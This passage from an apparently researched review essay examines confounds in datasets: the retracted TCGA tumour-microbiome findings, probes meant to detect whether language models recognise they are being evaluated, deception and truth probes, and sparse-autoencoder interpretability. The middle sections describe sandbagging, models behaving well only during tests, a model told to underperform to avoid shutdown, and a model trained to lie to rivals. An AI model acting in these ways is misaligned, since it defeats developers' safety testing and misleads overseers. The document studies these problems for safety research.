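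Sepich-Poore and colleagues addressed the miscounting by reanalysing the sequences. They removed human reads with several newer reference genomes, cleaned the microbial database, and kept only microbes for which they had found at least half of the genome. Except for viruses, each microbe also had to have a known association with people. Across 24 types of cancer, the average AUC for telling one type from another was 0.95 with tumour samples and 0.92 with blood. They also re-examined the cleaned counts that Gihawi and colleagues had published for three cancers, and found differences between the cancers that the critics had not looked for. This reanalysis is the best evidence for the original conclusion, but differences between hospitals could still explain the results, because it used the same samples.

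### A transformation that never sees the labels

Austin and Korem (2025), who had both signed the 2024 reply, raise a different challenge to the argument about zeros. In *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features*, they show that a pattern in normalised zeros does not by itself prove that information about the labels leaked into the data.

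Their example is the centred log-ratio, a common transformation that divides each microbe's share of a sample by the geometric mean of all the shares in that sample, then takes the logarithm. The calculation uses only one sample at a time, so no information from labels or from other samples can enter it. They simulated 50 positive and 50 negative samples, and included one microbe that was absent from all of them. They replaced its zeros with one millionth so that the logarithm would exist. The median geometric mean was 0.018 in the positive samples and 0.0009 in the negative ones. The absent microbe's typical values were therefore

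ln(0.000001 / 0.018) = −9.8 and ln(0.000001 / 0.0009) = −6.8.

The two groups did not overlap, so the absent microbe's value predicted the label perfectly, because it carried information about the rest of the sample. Austin and Korem conclude that a classifier may legitimately use such a value, but that nobody should read it as a finding about that microbe. They add that the empty table in the experiment also contained information, since the normalised values that Gihawi and colleagues put into it could reflect everything else in each sample.

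They then applied the centred log-ratio to the four microbes the critics highlighted. The transformed values differed significantly between the groups for three of them, including Hepandensovirus, but not for Mulikevirus. For one of the three, Nitrospira in lung cancer, they found that the raw counts already differed, although Gihawi and colleagues had reported no such shift.

Austin and Korem are right that the critics' observation does not by itself prove a leak, but their re-analysis explains less than they suggest. With thousands of samples, even a small difference between two groups can be statistically significant, and such a difference need not yield a cut-off that finds 90% of one cancer. Like the voom formula, the centred log-ratio also does not easily explain the repeated value. It would give 71 samples the same number to nine decimal places only if they all had the same geometric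 mean, which is very unlikely in real tissue. Something in the actual normalisation must have treated those samples as a group.

Calling the information legitimate is also a problem because a property of the whole sample is only as reliable as the counts used to calculate it. If most of those counts are human reads misclassified as microbial, an empty entry may accurately reflect how much human DNA escaped the filter. Austin and Korem leave the database errors outside the scope of their paper and state that they have not validated the original study or its normalisation.

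### The retraction

*Nature* retracted the original paper on 26 June 2024. In the notice, reproduced by Retraction Watch, the editors refer to concerns about the "robustness of specific microbial signatures". After expert reviewers considered the criticisms and the authors' responses, the editors concluded that some of the findings were affected and that the corresponding conclusions no longer had support. All the authors agreed to the retraction.

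The editors did not specify which findings they meant, or whether the fault lay in the counting, the normalisation or both. Rob Knight, the paper's corresponding author, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the retraction was warranted but that the major conclusions are true, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*. The retraction is an official judgement that the published evidence was inadequate. The authors agreed to it, but that does not mean they abandoned the idea.

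By then, other researchers had reused the data in more than a dozen studies. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin had used the normalised table to predict patients' survival and response to drugs. In their *Retraction Note*, they report that they repeated the work with an updated method and could not reproduce their results. Another study had linked bacteria to survival in adrenocortical carcinoma, the cancer with the shrimp virus. The journal published an *Expression of Concern* (2024) about it while the researchers re-analysed their data.

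### Later analyses of the same samples

Ge and colleagues, a team that included several of the original critics, extended the re-count to all 5,734 whole-genome samples then available from TCGA. For the 4,550 samples that both studies covered, they compared every entry with at least ten reads in either study. Half of the original counts in this comparison were at least 56 times too high. They left out TCGA's RNA samples because any bacterial sequences in them were almost certainly contaminants. The laboratories had captured RNA by a long tail that human messenger RNA has and bacterial RNA generally lacks.

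They found no evidence of a microbial community in any type of cancer. The most common species were mostly ones that live on the skin or in the mouth or gut. *E. coli* appeared in 4,440 samples, and baker's yeast, a frequent contaminant in sequencing centres, appeared in 2,312.

The same counts did include human papillomavirus (HPV), an established cause of cancer. Of 64 cervical tumours, 50 had more than 1,000 reads from some strain of HPV. Only one of 66 non-tumour samples from cervical-cancer patients had that many reads from HPV-16, the most common strain in the tumours. This makes it harder to argue that the stricter filters remove everything.

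*Revisiting the cancer microbiome using PRISM*, a 2025 study, applied a different method to RNA from eight types of cancer, including more than 3,000 TCGA sequencing runs. It classed most of the apparent microbial content as likely contamination or artefact. *Rethinking the tumor microbiome*, a 2026 review, describes the signal in many TCGA tumours as often indistinguishable from noise, but concludes that bacteria probably do live in tumours, in much smaller numbers than researchers had thought.

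Ma, Su and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of the two sides in *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability*. They compared the newer, cleaned counts from Sepich-Poore and colleagues with the counts from Ge and colleagues, which had 1,808 tumours in common. For each of 24 cancers, they tested whether one team's profile resembled the other team's profile of the same cancer more than its profiles of different cancers. It did for 19 cancers when they started from the Sepich-Poore counts, and for 20 when they started from the Ge counts. They concluded that the signatures are biological features and not artefacts of processing.

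Only the second half of that conclusion follows. Agreement between two methods is good evidence that the pattern is not an artefact of either method. But both teams analysed sequences from the same samples, so a contaminant that entered at the hospital would appear in both sets of counts. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for batch effects because there were too few samples of each cancer.

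Their other tests suggest that the counts are reliable for some purposes but not others. Both sets identified HPV infections well when compared with clinical tests. Neither reliably detected *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium that causes stomach cancer, or the hepatitis B virus in liver cancer. The two sets yielded 85 associations between a microbe and patients' survival, but only four microbes appeared in both. Randomly shuffled samples produced about as many associations as the real data.

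Evidence from outside the sequencing files is more useful for deciding whether a particular microbe was in the tumour. *HumanFilt*, a 2026 study of rectal cancer, removed human reads more strictly than usual and still found Fusobacterium, a genus long associated with cancers of the bowel. The sequencing results broadly agreed with fluorescent staining of the tissue, which shows bacteria under a microscope without relying on a genome database.

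To test the broader claim that each cancer has its own microbial community, researchers would need new samples, with several types of cancer from each hospital and in each sequencing batch. They would also need to process empty tubes alongside the tumours, since any bacteria found in an empty tube must have come from the laboratory. The independent study behind the list of 184 genera used 811 contamination controls, but it did not use the TCGA samples.

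## Language models that seem to know they are being tested: the layout of the prompt

In the earlier cases, the suspect data were the model's own training data. The prompts that researchers use to train probes on a finished model's internal activity are also a dataset, with its own confounds. This has become a problem in the study of evaluation awareness, the apparent ability of large language models to tell a test from ordinary use, which developers call deployment.

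Developers test a model before release to find out, for example, whether it would deceive its users or help someone make a weapon. The results are useful only if the model behaves the same way after release. A model that recognised tests might behave well only during them, or it might deliberately give poor answers to questions about dangerous subjects, which researchers call sandbagging.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that asking a model whether a prompt looks like a test may produce the awareness that researchers want to measure, because the question itself mentions testing. System cards, the reports developers publish with new models, therefore tend to rely on what a model writes while reasoning. A second language model reads this text and counts explicit statements that the task looks like a test.

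Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, call this count a lower bound, since a model may recognise a test without writing so. They cite the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of Claude Opus 4.6 with its predecessor, Opus 4.5, reported in Anthropic's 2026 card for the newer model. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being evaluated unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A probe might detect recognition that a model doesn't express in its written reasoning.

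### Building a probe for evaluation awareness

Nguyen and colleagues studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model with 80 layers. The probe they relied on most came from 203 short questions, such as whether the model was aware of undergoing an evaluation. Each question appeared once with the answer "yes" and once with the answer "no", and they recorded the model's internal activity at the answer. They then averaged the activity for each kind of answer and subtracted one average from the other:

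v = mean activity for "being tested" − mean activity for "not being tested"

The result, v, is a direction in the space of the model's activity. A new prompt's score was the average, over all its tokens (words or parts of words), of how far the activity at each token lay along v. A threshold on this score separated test-like prompts from the rest.

Nguyen and colleagues tried the probe on part of the Situational Awareness Dataset, which mixes prompts from tests with requests from users. The probe's AUC was 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction in the same layer, 0.584 for prompt length alone and 0.598 for the number of special characters. They concluded from these comparisons that the probe had learned something meaningful about evaluation. They then applied it to four collections of prompts that test models for deception, and it classified between 37% and 100% of each collection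 as test-like. This suggested that models might already represent these tests as artificial.

The probe's mistakes suggest that tests can differ from chats in more than length and special characters. For instance, when some users asked the model to find the three least common values in a list of numbers, the probe classified their requests as tests. Nguyen and colleagues also noticed that prompts classified as tests often contained more structure or formatting. The probe may therefore respond to a prompt's resemblance to a benchmark, a standard set of questions that developers use to compare models.

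### Separating layout from context

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this with a crossed design. One factor was the context, meaning whether a prompt came from a test or from a user. The other was the format, either a rigid benchmark layout or free text. This required four datasets:

- Benchmark questions from a test came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three widely used collections of exam questions and arithmetic problems.
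- Free-text requests from users came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Devbunova used only the first message of each.
- User requests in benchmark format were ShareGPT messages that another language model, DeepSeek-V3, had rewritten. A casual question might become a formal one with four lettered options.
- Free-text prompts from a test were the opening lines of dialogues in MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about conversations.

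The ShareGPT messages originally had a median length of 113 characters, compared with 248 for the benchmark questions. Devbunova selected messages so that the two groups had similar lengths, leaving 1,076 prompts in each. The probes were classifiers trained on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token of each prompt.

The standard probe learned to separate benchmark questions from free-text user requests, as in earlier work. A second, "paired" probe was trained on 80% of all four datasets, so the format no longer predicted the context. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe, using activity from layer 24, classified as evaluation.

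| Prompts | Intended context | Format | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | Test | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from MuTual | Test | Free text | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT | Use | Free text | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT, rewritten | Use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe classified prompts almost entirely by their format. Rewriting a user's request as a benchmark question moved it into the evaluation class, while the test items in free text all went into the other class. When DeepSeek-V3 made the tone of ShareGPT messages academic but kept them as free text, almost none changed class, so formal language was not responsible. Devbunova also found that some of the benchmark-style rewrites accidentally included an answer. Removing these answers raised the share classified as evaluation from 55–70% to about 94%.

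Some of the 94.5% may not be mistakes. People rarely send a chatbot a question with four lettered options, so a person shown one would reasonably guess that it came from a test. The benchmark layout may well predict testing in an ideal sample too, so it may not be an artefact. The rewritten requests are also artificial, since no user sent them. The experiment is clearer evidence of what the standard probe detects than of the probe being wrong.

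The distinction still matters for safety. Developers who want realistic tests will remove the benchmark layout first. A probe that responds to layout would then classify the new tests as ordinary use, even if the model had recognised them by some other cue. The MuTual result shows how this could happen, but it is weak evidence about awareness because an opening line of dialogue without its question has little to identify it as a test, and the model may not have recognised it either.

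### What the paired probe may have learned

The paired probe's 7.2% may not reflect a successful correction, because all of its deployment prompts, in both formats, derive from ShareGPT and none of its evaluation prompts do. The probe could separate the two contexts by the source of their text, without any information about testing. This is an inference from how the datasets were built, not one of Devbunova's findings, although the paper acknowledges that some of the datasets are proxies.

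The probe could recognise the source in several ways. Rewriting a message changes its layout but preserves the user's topic, and ChatGPT users ask about different things from the writers of school exams. DeepSeek-V3 may also use phrasing that appears in every rewritten question and in no original benchmark item. Among the free-text prompts, the MuTual lines of dialogue read differently from requests to a chatbot. They were also shorter, because Devbunova matched lengths only for the standard comparison.

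The probe's 100% accuracy on MuTual makes this explanation more plausible. If little in an opening line identifies it as a test, a probe that detects the model's awareness is unlikely to be right every time, but one that recognises MuTual's style could be. The held-out prompts came from the same four datasets as the training prompts, so they could not show which of the two the probe was detecting.

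Devbunova also applied both probes to 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, which test whether a model will comply with harmful requests. Neither probe classified any of them as evaluation. We would expect this if the probes had learned to recognise their training sources, since those did not include either benchmark. Alternatively, the model may represent a harmful request in free text as something a real user would send. Still, it would be strange for a probe that detected testing in general to classify every MuTual line as evaluation but no HarmBench prompt.

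The source explanation would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could rewrite exam questions as casual requests, using the same model that turned casual requests into exam questions, and try the probe on collections that contributed nothing to its training. They could also train a second probe to separate ShareGPT from another collection of user requests. If this second probe worked equally well, the paired probe's accuracy would be weak evidence that the model recognises tests.

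### Thirty-six ways to describe a test

Matching the text exactly removes differences in source. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, preprint, August 2026) does this by placing six descriptions of an evaluation and six of ordinary deployment around identical task text. In one evaluation description, an oversight team is monitoring the model in a supervised trial. Each of the 36 possible pairs of an evaluation description and a deployment description yields a probe direction, calculated by the same subtraction of averages that Nguyen and colleagues used.

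Noël then asked whether larger models score higher, because earlier studies had disagreed. Chaudhary and colleagues reported in 2025 that evaluation awareness increases with model size, while Manek found in 2026 that it decreases. The table shows scores for four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Every row uses the monitored trial as the evaluation description. The score is the distance between the probe's AUC and 0.5 in the layer where that distance is largest, so a score of 0.170 corresponds to an AUC of 0.67 (or 0.33, since the score ignores the sign of the direction).

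| Deployment description | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent midway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model serving an application | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would conclude that awareness grows with model size after contrasting the monitored trial with an agent's job, but would conclude the opposite after contrasting it with a private chat. Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative. The results of both earlier studies fall within the range of these correlations.

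A correlation based on four points can easily be noise, and the −0.82 is almost entirely due to the smallest model. To check this, Noël divided the test items into halves and calculated each pair's slope on each half. The two sets of slopes had a correlation of 0.776, so the wording has a substantial and repeatable effect on the slopes of these four models, beyond the effect of which items were in the test. Four models are still not a good sample of all models.

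### How little of the score belongs to the model

Noël also found that differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in the scores. The rest came from the wording, the test items and various interactions. The most damaging interaction is between model and wording, because it means that the ranking of the models changes with the description. A description that raised every model's score by the same amount would leave the ranking unchanged.

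A formula from psychological testing expresses how reliable a ranking is:

reliability = M / (M + W/k + I/n + R/(kn))

Here M is the variance between the models' average scores, W and I are the variances from models responding differently to different wordings and to different samples of test items, respectively, and R is the remaining variance. k is the number of pairs of descriptions, and n is the number of item samples. A reliability of 1 would mean that the ranking did not depend on these choices.

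With one pair of descriptions and one sample of items, the reliability was 0.018. Adding unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, because W stays the same, while adding unlimited descriptions would raise it to 0.541.

The 0.8% is easy to overinterpret. If the four models hardly differ in evaluation awareness, they would account for little of the variation even with a perfect measure, and all four are small models from a single family. Noël repeated the experiment on six models from the Qwen3 family and four from OLMo-2, the largest with 32 billion parameters. The correlations were again both negative and positive, ranging from −0.62 to +1.00 in one family and from −0.84 to +1.00 in the other. The reliability of a single pair ranged from 0.012 to 0.263 across the three families, so the exact figures for one family do not apply to another. Most pairs in every family gave a positive correlation,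 so a modest real increase with size remains possible. When Noël corrected Chaudhary and colleagues' result for selecting the best layer, it fell only from 0.600 to 0.561.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found something similar with probes for deception. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B to distinguish instructions to be honest from instructions to deceive. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the training facts. On Llama 3.3 70B, the wording explained 71.0%, so the effect is not confined to small models.

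### The words in the test set

The prompts used to score a probe can be confounded too. Noël used 400 items from the same part of the Situational Awareness Dataset that Nguyen and colleagues used. The items labelled as testing are multiple-choice questions, and those labelled as deployment are real user requests. A simple classifier that received only the word counts for each item separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "would" indicated a test, while "write" and "me" indicated a user request.

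Length alone gave 0.595, close to the figure Nguyen and colleagues obtained. Their check was accurate but too narrow, since it excluded length but not wording, a much larger surface difference. The word counts do not show that the probe used vocabulary. As Noël points out, the word classifier also had an advantage, because it trained on labelled items from this set and the probe did not. But because surface wording separates the classes so well, a high score on this set is weak evidence that a direction represents testing.

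Noël estimated how well a meaningless direction could do by randomly swapping which answers counted as "being tested" and leaving the rest of the method unchanged. Running the method on an untrained model is a related control. For four Qwen2.5 models, the meaningless directions reached 70% to 116% of Manek's published scores. Nguyen and colleagues' random direction did far worse, but they tested it only in the layer they had already chosen for their probe, rather than picking the layer where it scored best. Their probe's score of 0.816 is well above what meaningless directions achieved in Noël's small models, but the same limit may not apply to a model with 70 billion parameters.

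### Evidence that models do distinguish tests

These results concern the probes. They don't show that models fail to notice tests, and both Devbunova and Noël say so.

The most direct evidence is behavioural. Needham and colleagues (2025) gave leading models transcripts from evaluations and from real use and asked which was which. Devbunova reports that the models' AUC was about 0.83, compared with about 0.92 for people. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the cues included evaluation terminology, tools for submitting an answer and unusually formal exchanges. Reliance on superficial cues is less of a problem here than for a probe, because a model that recognises tests by their submission tools still recognises them. The experiment does not establish whether models make the distinction when nobody asks, or whether the distinction affects their behaviour.

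Researchers can test whether a direction in a model's internal activity affects its behaviour by adding that direction while the model is writing, which is called steering. Hua and colleagues trained a model to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) to its programs during evaluations but not in deployment. According to Donnelly and colleagues, steering the model towards deployment reduced this behaviour. So activity related to evaluation can control what a model does, at least when researchers have trained it to behave differently in tests.

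Steering experiments also need a control. Nguyen and colleagues told their model to answer questions about hazardous subjects badly to avoid being shut down, which reduced its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with their probe's direction restored less than 5% of the loss, whereas adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the model was in deployment restored 83%. They also steered with features that a separate tool had found in the model. The best relevant feature restored 25%, but a feature for Japanese emoticons restored about 22%. Almost any disturbance might interfere with the instruction to answer badly, so a change in behaviour does not by itself show that the direction represents testing.

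Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, offer the best evidence from probes built with matched prompts. They used Hua and colleagues' 16 pairs, in which the same task follows either a statement such as "You are talking to a real user" or one such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They tested whether the resulting direction distinguished prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark, from real user requests in the WildChat collection. In all six models, the best layer's AUC exceeded 0.7, and random directions did worse.

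Heidari and colleagues argue that the direction is unlikely to depend mainly on surface features, because the paired prompts are alike in style and content. Matching the pairs removes such differences from the data used to build the probe, but they test it on MASK and WildChat, which they acknowledge still differ in topic, style and length. A direction that partly represented formality could therefore separate the two collections without representing testing.

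The steering results are harder to explain in this way. Steering towards the evaluation side added about 1.5 points, on a scale from 0 to 3, to one Qwen3 model's average score for written statements about being evaluated. It added about 0.7 and 0.2 points in two other models and had an irregular effect in a fourth. A direction that represented only formality would probably not make a model write about being tested. Without steering, however, the probe's score for a prompt had little relation to whether the model mentioned a test. In four of the six models, the strongest correlation was no stronger than those produced by random directions. The direction may represent the idea of an evaluation without indicating whether the model classifies the current prompt as one.

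### A model with a visible signal

Donnelly and colleagues tried to create a case in which researchers could check whether a model believed it was being evaluated. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to their replies whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model to use the symbol without discussing evaluation in its reasoning. The symbol then served as a label for each prompt.

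The symbol appeared in 99.7% of replies to MMLU questions but in only 5.0% of replies to HarmBench requests. But the prompt's format was not the only influence. Telling the model that the interaction was not an evaluation reduced the MMLU figure to 0.1%, and telling it that the interaction was an evaluation raised the HarmBench figure to 94.3%. Steering along a direction built from Hua and colleagues' 16 pairs also changed the HarmBench figure, raising it to 40.8% or lowering it to 0.2%.

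Used as a probe, the same direction predicted the symbol no better than chance, with a median AUC of 0.485 across four datasets, measured just before the model began to reason. The best of the ten probes reached 0.661. On one dataset, BBH, the direction's AUC was 0.931, but the BBH prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.973.

The failure is not conclusive, because Donnelly and colleagues trained the model on benchmark questions that it had answered with the symbol and on ordinary chats that it had answered without it. The symbol may therefore be partly a learned response to the benchmark format, and a good probe for awareness would not necessarily predict it. Even so, the experiment shows that a direction can strongly influence a model's behaviour and still be a poor way to read its state, so successful steering can't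 validate a probe.

### When the truth and the expected answer coincide

A probe for truth can have the same defect as the standard probe for evaluation. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a simple game. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and someone then asks for it. The model should tell the truth to an ally and the opposite to a rival.

| Listener | Secret bit | Answer the game prescribes |
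|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a probe only on conversations with allies, because honest examples are easier to find. The secret bit and the prescribed answer are identical in every example. The researcher may call the result a truth probe, but training it to detect the prescribed answer would have produced exactly the same probe. The two interpretations make opposite predictions only when the listener is a rival, and there the AUCs must satisfy

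AUC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUC for the truth.

In the main experiment, Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing the game until it lied to rivals every time. When the listener was a rival, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUC for the truth of 0.006 in the final layer. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals had an AUC of 1.000 on the same recordings, so the truth was still available in the model's activity. The first probe's score is what one would expect if that probe had learned the prescribed answer, and it does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

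This correction is better controlled than the paired probe for evaluation. A conversation with a rival differs from the matching conversation with an ally by a single word, so the probe can't separate them by their source. However, the second probe had about twice as many examples, so the comparison shows that the truth could be recovered but not how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels.

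Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B different instructions to deceive rivals and compared two probes trained on conversations with allies. One was retrained for each instruction, and the other was trained once and then kept fixed. For one instruction, both probes identified the truth perfectly in new conversations with allies, but in conversations with rivals the retrained probe had an AUC of 0.080 and the fixed probe had an AUC of 0.986. Testing the retrained probe on additional honest examples would therefore not have revealed the problem. The model and the conversations were the same for both probes, so a researcher who retrained the probe for every condition could have mistaken a change in the probe for a change in the model.

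The prompt in the main experiment states the secret bit, so the successful probe may detect a retained copy of those words rather than something the model worked out. In another version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. The probe then performed at chance up to layer 16 and reached an AUC of 1.000 only in later layers, which is evidence against copying. But the models that played this version did not lie to rivals consistently, so this version does not reproduce the main result. A perfect AUC also does not show that the model uses the information. Steering the consistently lying Gemma model along the successful probe's direction produced at most two truthful answers in 1,000.

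Jayabahu does not claim that this ambiguity explains the poor results of deception probes in other studies. For instance, Natarajan and colleagues' baseline probe had an AUC of 0.374 on one set of lies, and changing the wording of the training instructions raised it to 0.697. Training on both honest and deceptive conversations would help to rule out the ambiguity, but it requires examples in which researchers already know that the model is lying, and they may have none for a model they have not yet caught lying.

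## Language-model features that come from the text fed in

A probe for evaluation awareness starts with a concept that a researcher has chosen. To find out what else a language model represents, researchers often start with a neuron, which is one of the numbers in a layer's activity. They run a large collection of text through the model and list the ten or twenty passages in which that number is highest. If most of the passages mention rivers, they conclude that the neuron detects rivers. They can do the same with a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons. They can only describe the neuron or direction in terms of things that occur in the collection, so the choice of text can affect what it appears to mean.

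### One neuron, several meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how large this effect can be. BERT is an early language model from Google, and the version they used summarises a sentence as 768 numbers. The sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the final layer differed between datasets. The top questions from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and reported an event, while those from novels described people taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. A researcher who saw only one of these lists could have confidently described the neuron from it.

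To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues took 624,712 sentences from four collections and showed annotators sets of ten. Some sets contained the sentences that most strongly activated one of 25 randomly chosen neurons or one of 33 random directions, and another 29 sets contained random sentences. Two annotators judged each set without knowing whether its sentences were top-activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of random sentences. On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

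The result for random directions is more surprising, because nothing in training should give them a meaning, yet people could describe them as easily as they described neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by the way BERT arranges sentences. BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers, so the sentences furthest along any direction often come from the same cluster. Similarly, the ten most north-easterly houses in a country are probably in one village, but "north-east" does not mean that village, and in another country the houses would be in a different one. The four collections also occupied different regions of BERT's space, and a simple classifier could tell which collection a sentence came from using only its 768 numbers.

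Some of the patterns may have come from the annotators, who differed greatly in how often they found a pattern. They also knew which collection each set came from, and this could have influenced their descriptions.

Some directions in BERT do seem to keep a stable meaning across texts, often one connected with common words such as "can" and "is". Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within one collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of the pairs of neuron and word. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, but in most of these the frequency either rose in all four or fell in all four. If the collections were unrelated, the four would agree in this way in only one case in eight. Reading the top ten sentences from one collection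 is nevertheless a poor way to find directions with a stable meaning.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single neurons are also hard to name because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. This can work if only a few features are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on a model's activity to find such directions. It works in four steps:

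1. It receives h, the list of numbers that describes the model's activity at one token.
2. An encoder turns h into a much longer list, z, in which nearly all the numbers are zero.
3. A decoder multiplies each remaining number by the matching direction in a learned dictionary and adds up the results. With d₁, d₂ and so on for the directions and b for a constant, the reconstruction is ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b.
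4. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to reduce a loss, averaged over millions of tokens.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard loss, which for one token is

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …).

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second grows with the size of the numbers in z, which encourages the autoencoder to use few entries. The constant λ sets the balance between the two. For example, a short sum might have an error of 4 and coefficients that add up to 10, while a longer sum has an error of 1 and coefficients that add up to 20. The longer sum has the lower loss when λ = 0.1 (3 against 5), but the short sum has the lower loss when λ = 0.5 (9 against 11). Some newer versions drop the second term and keep only the k largest numbers in z.

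An entry is in the dictionary because it helps reconstruct the model's activity on the training text. Neither term in the loss measures what an entry means or whether the model uses it. Researchers usually call the entries features, but the loss does not guarantee everything that name implies.

A dictionary can have tens of thousands of entries, so researchers use a language model to describe them. The model reads the passages that activate an entry most strongly and writes a short description. It then receives the description with new passages and predicts which ones activate the entry. If its predictions are accurate, the entry gets a high interpretability score.

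### Readable features in a random network

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether such scores depend on anything a model has learned. They used Pythia, a family of openly available language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on normal Pythia models and on copies in which they had replaced trained parameters with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In some copies they kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the model's input. In others they randomised these too, though each token had the same embedding wherever it appeared. They also used the Pythia models as they were before any training.

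A control experiment kept a trained model's parameters but replaced a token's embedding with fresh random noise each time the token appeared. The table summarises the results for the largest model, with 100 entries sampled from each autoencoder. The last column refers to the passages that activated an entry most strongly.

| Model | Parameters after the input | Token embeddings | Interpretability score | Variety of tokens |
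|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained | High | Increases in later layers |
| Random, embeddings kept | Random | Trained | Similar to trained | Low |
| Fully random | Random | Random, fixed for each token | Similar to trained | Low |
| Before training | Initial values | Initial values | Similar to trained | Low |
| Control | Trained | New noise each time | Near chance | High throughout |

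The score was an AUC, based on a task in which the scoring model saw passages with some tokens marked and had to decide, from the description, whether the marked tokens activated the entry. Measures of reconstruction quality were also broadly similar for the trained and random models. Among the smallest models, the random versions had lower interpretability scores, which agrees with an earlier finding that such scores could distinguish trained from random single-layer networks. The gap narrowed as the models grew.

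The variety of tokens that an entry responds to did separate trained from random models. Heap and colleagues measured it by entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is each token's share of the entry's total activation. An entry that responds to one token has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to four has an entropy of 1.39. An entry in layer 20 of one fully random model responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its automatic description didn't include the shared word and instead referred to people or entities with authority over something. An entry in an untrained model responded to "trainers" whether the word meant tennis coaches, training equipment or running shoes.

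High entropy alone is not a sign of learning, since the control had it too. The trained model differed because some of its entries combined high entropy with a high interpretability score, meaning they responded to many different tokens that a single description could still cover. Heap and colleagues also measured how well the model predicted text when they replaced its activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction. This standard check is meaningless for random models, which predict text very poorly with or without the replacement.

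### What the random network keeps from the text

A network with random parameters can produce readable entries because its input is already orderly. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so part of a token's embedding can remain in later layers. If "Stark" always has the same embedding, it will leave a similar trace wherever it appears. Most words are rare, which provides the sparse structure that the autoencoder is designed to find. The control supports this explanation, because its trained parameters did not produce readable entries when tokens had no consistent embedding.

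Heap and colleagues express the idea with a simple model. Let the input be x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of underlying features and D contains their directions. A layer that multiplies x by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The layer changes the directions but not the sparse list, so an autoencoder may find the list after the layer as well as before it, even if W is untrained.

They also consider a second possibility, that a random network adds sparse structure of its own. In small experiments, they passed Gaussian noise through a random two-layer network, after which the autoencoder could reconstruct it with fewer active entries. This structure would be a processing artefact, whereas the first explanation traces the structure to the text. They leave open which explanation matters more in language models.

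A readable entry is therefore weak evidence about what training has taught a model. The entry for "Stark" reflects the word's presence in the text, but does not establish that the model has acquired a concept. Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may also capture learned computation, but that an average interpretability score cannot show how much of it they capture.

### When the training text leaves a feature out

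The text also affects which entries an autoencoder finds. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) trained two autoencoders on the activity of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chatbot. One used activity recorded while the model processed general web text, and the other used activity from conversations with chatbots. Each autoencoder had a dictionary of 32,768 entries and trained on 400 million tokens. The web text had the same chat layout as the conversations, so layout alone does not explain the differences between their entries.

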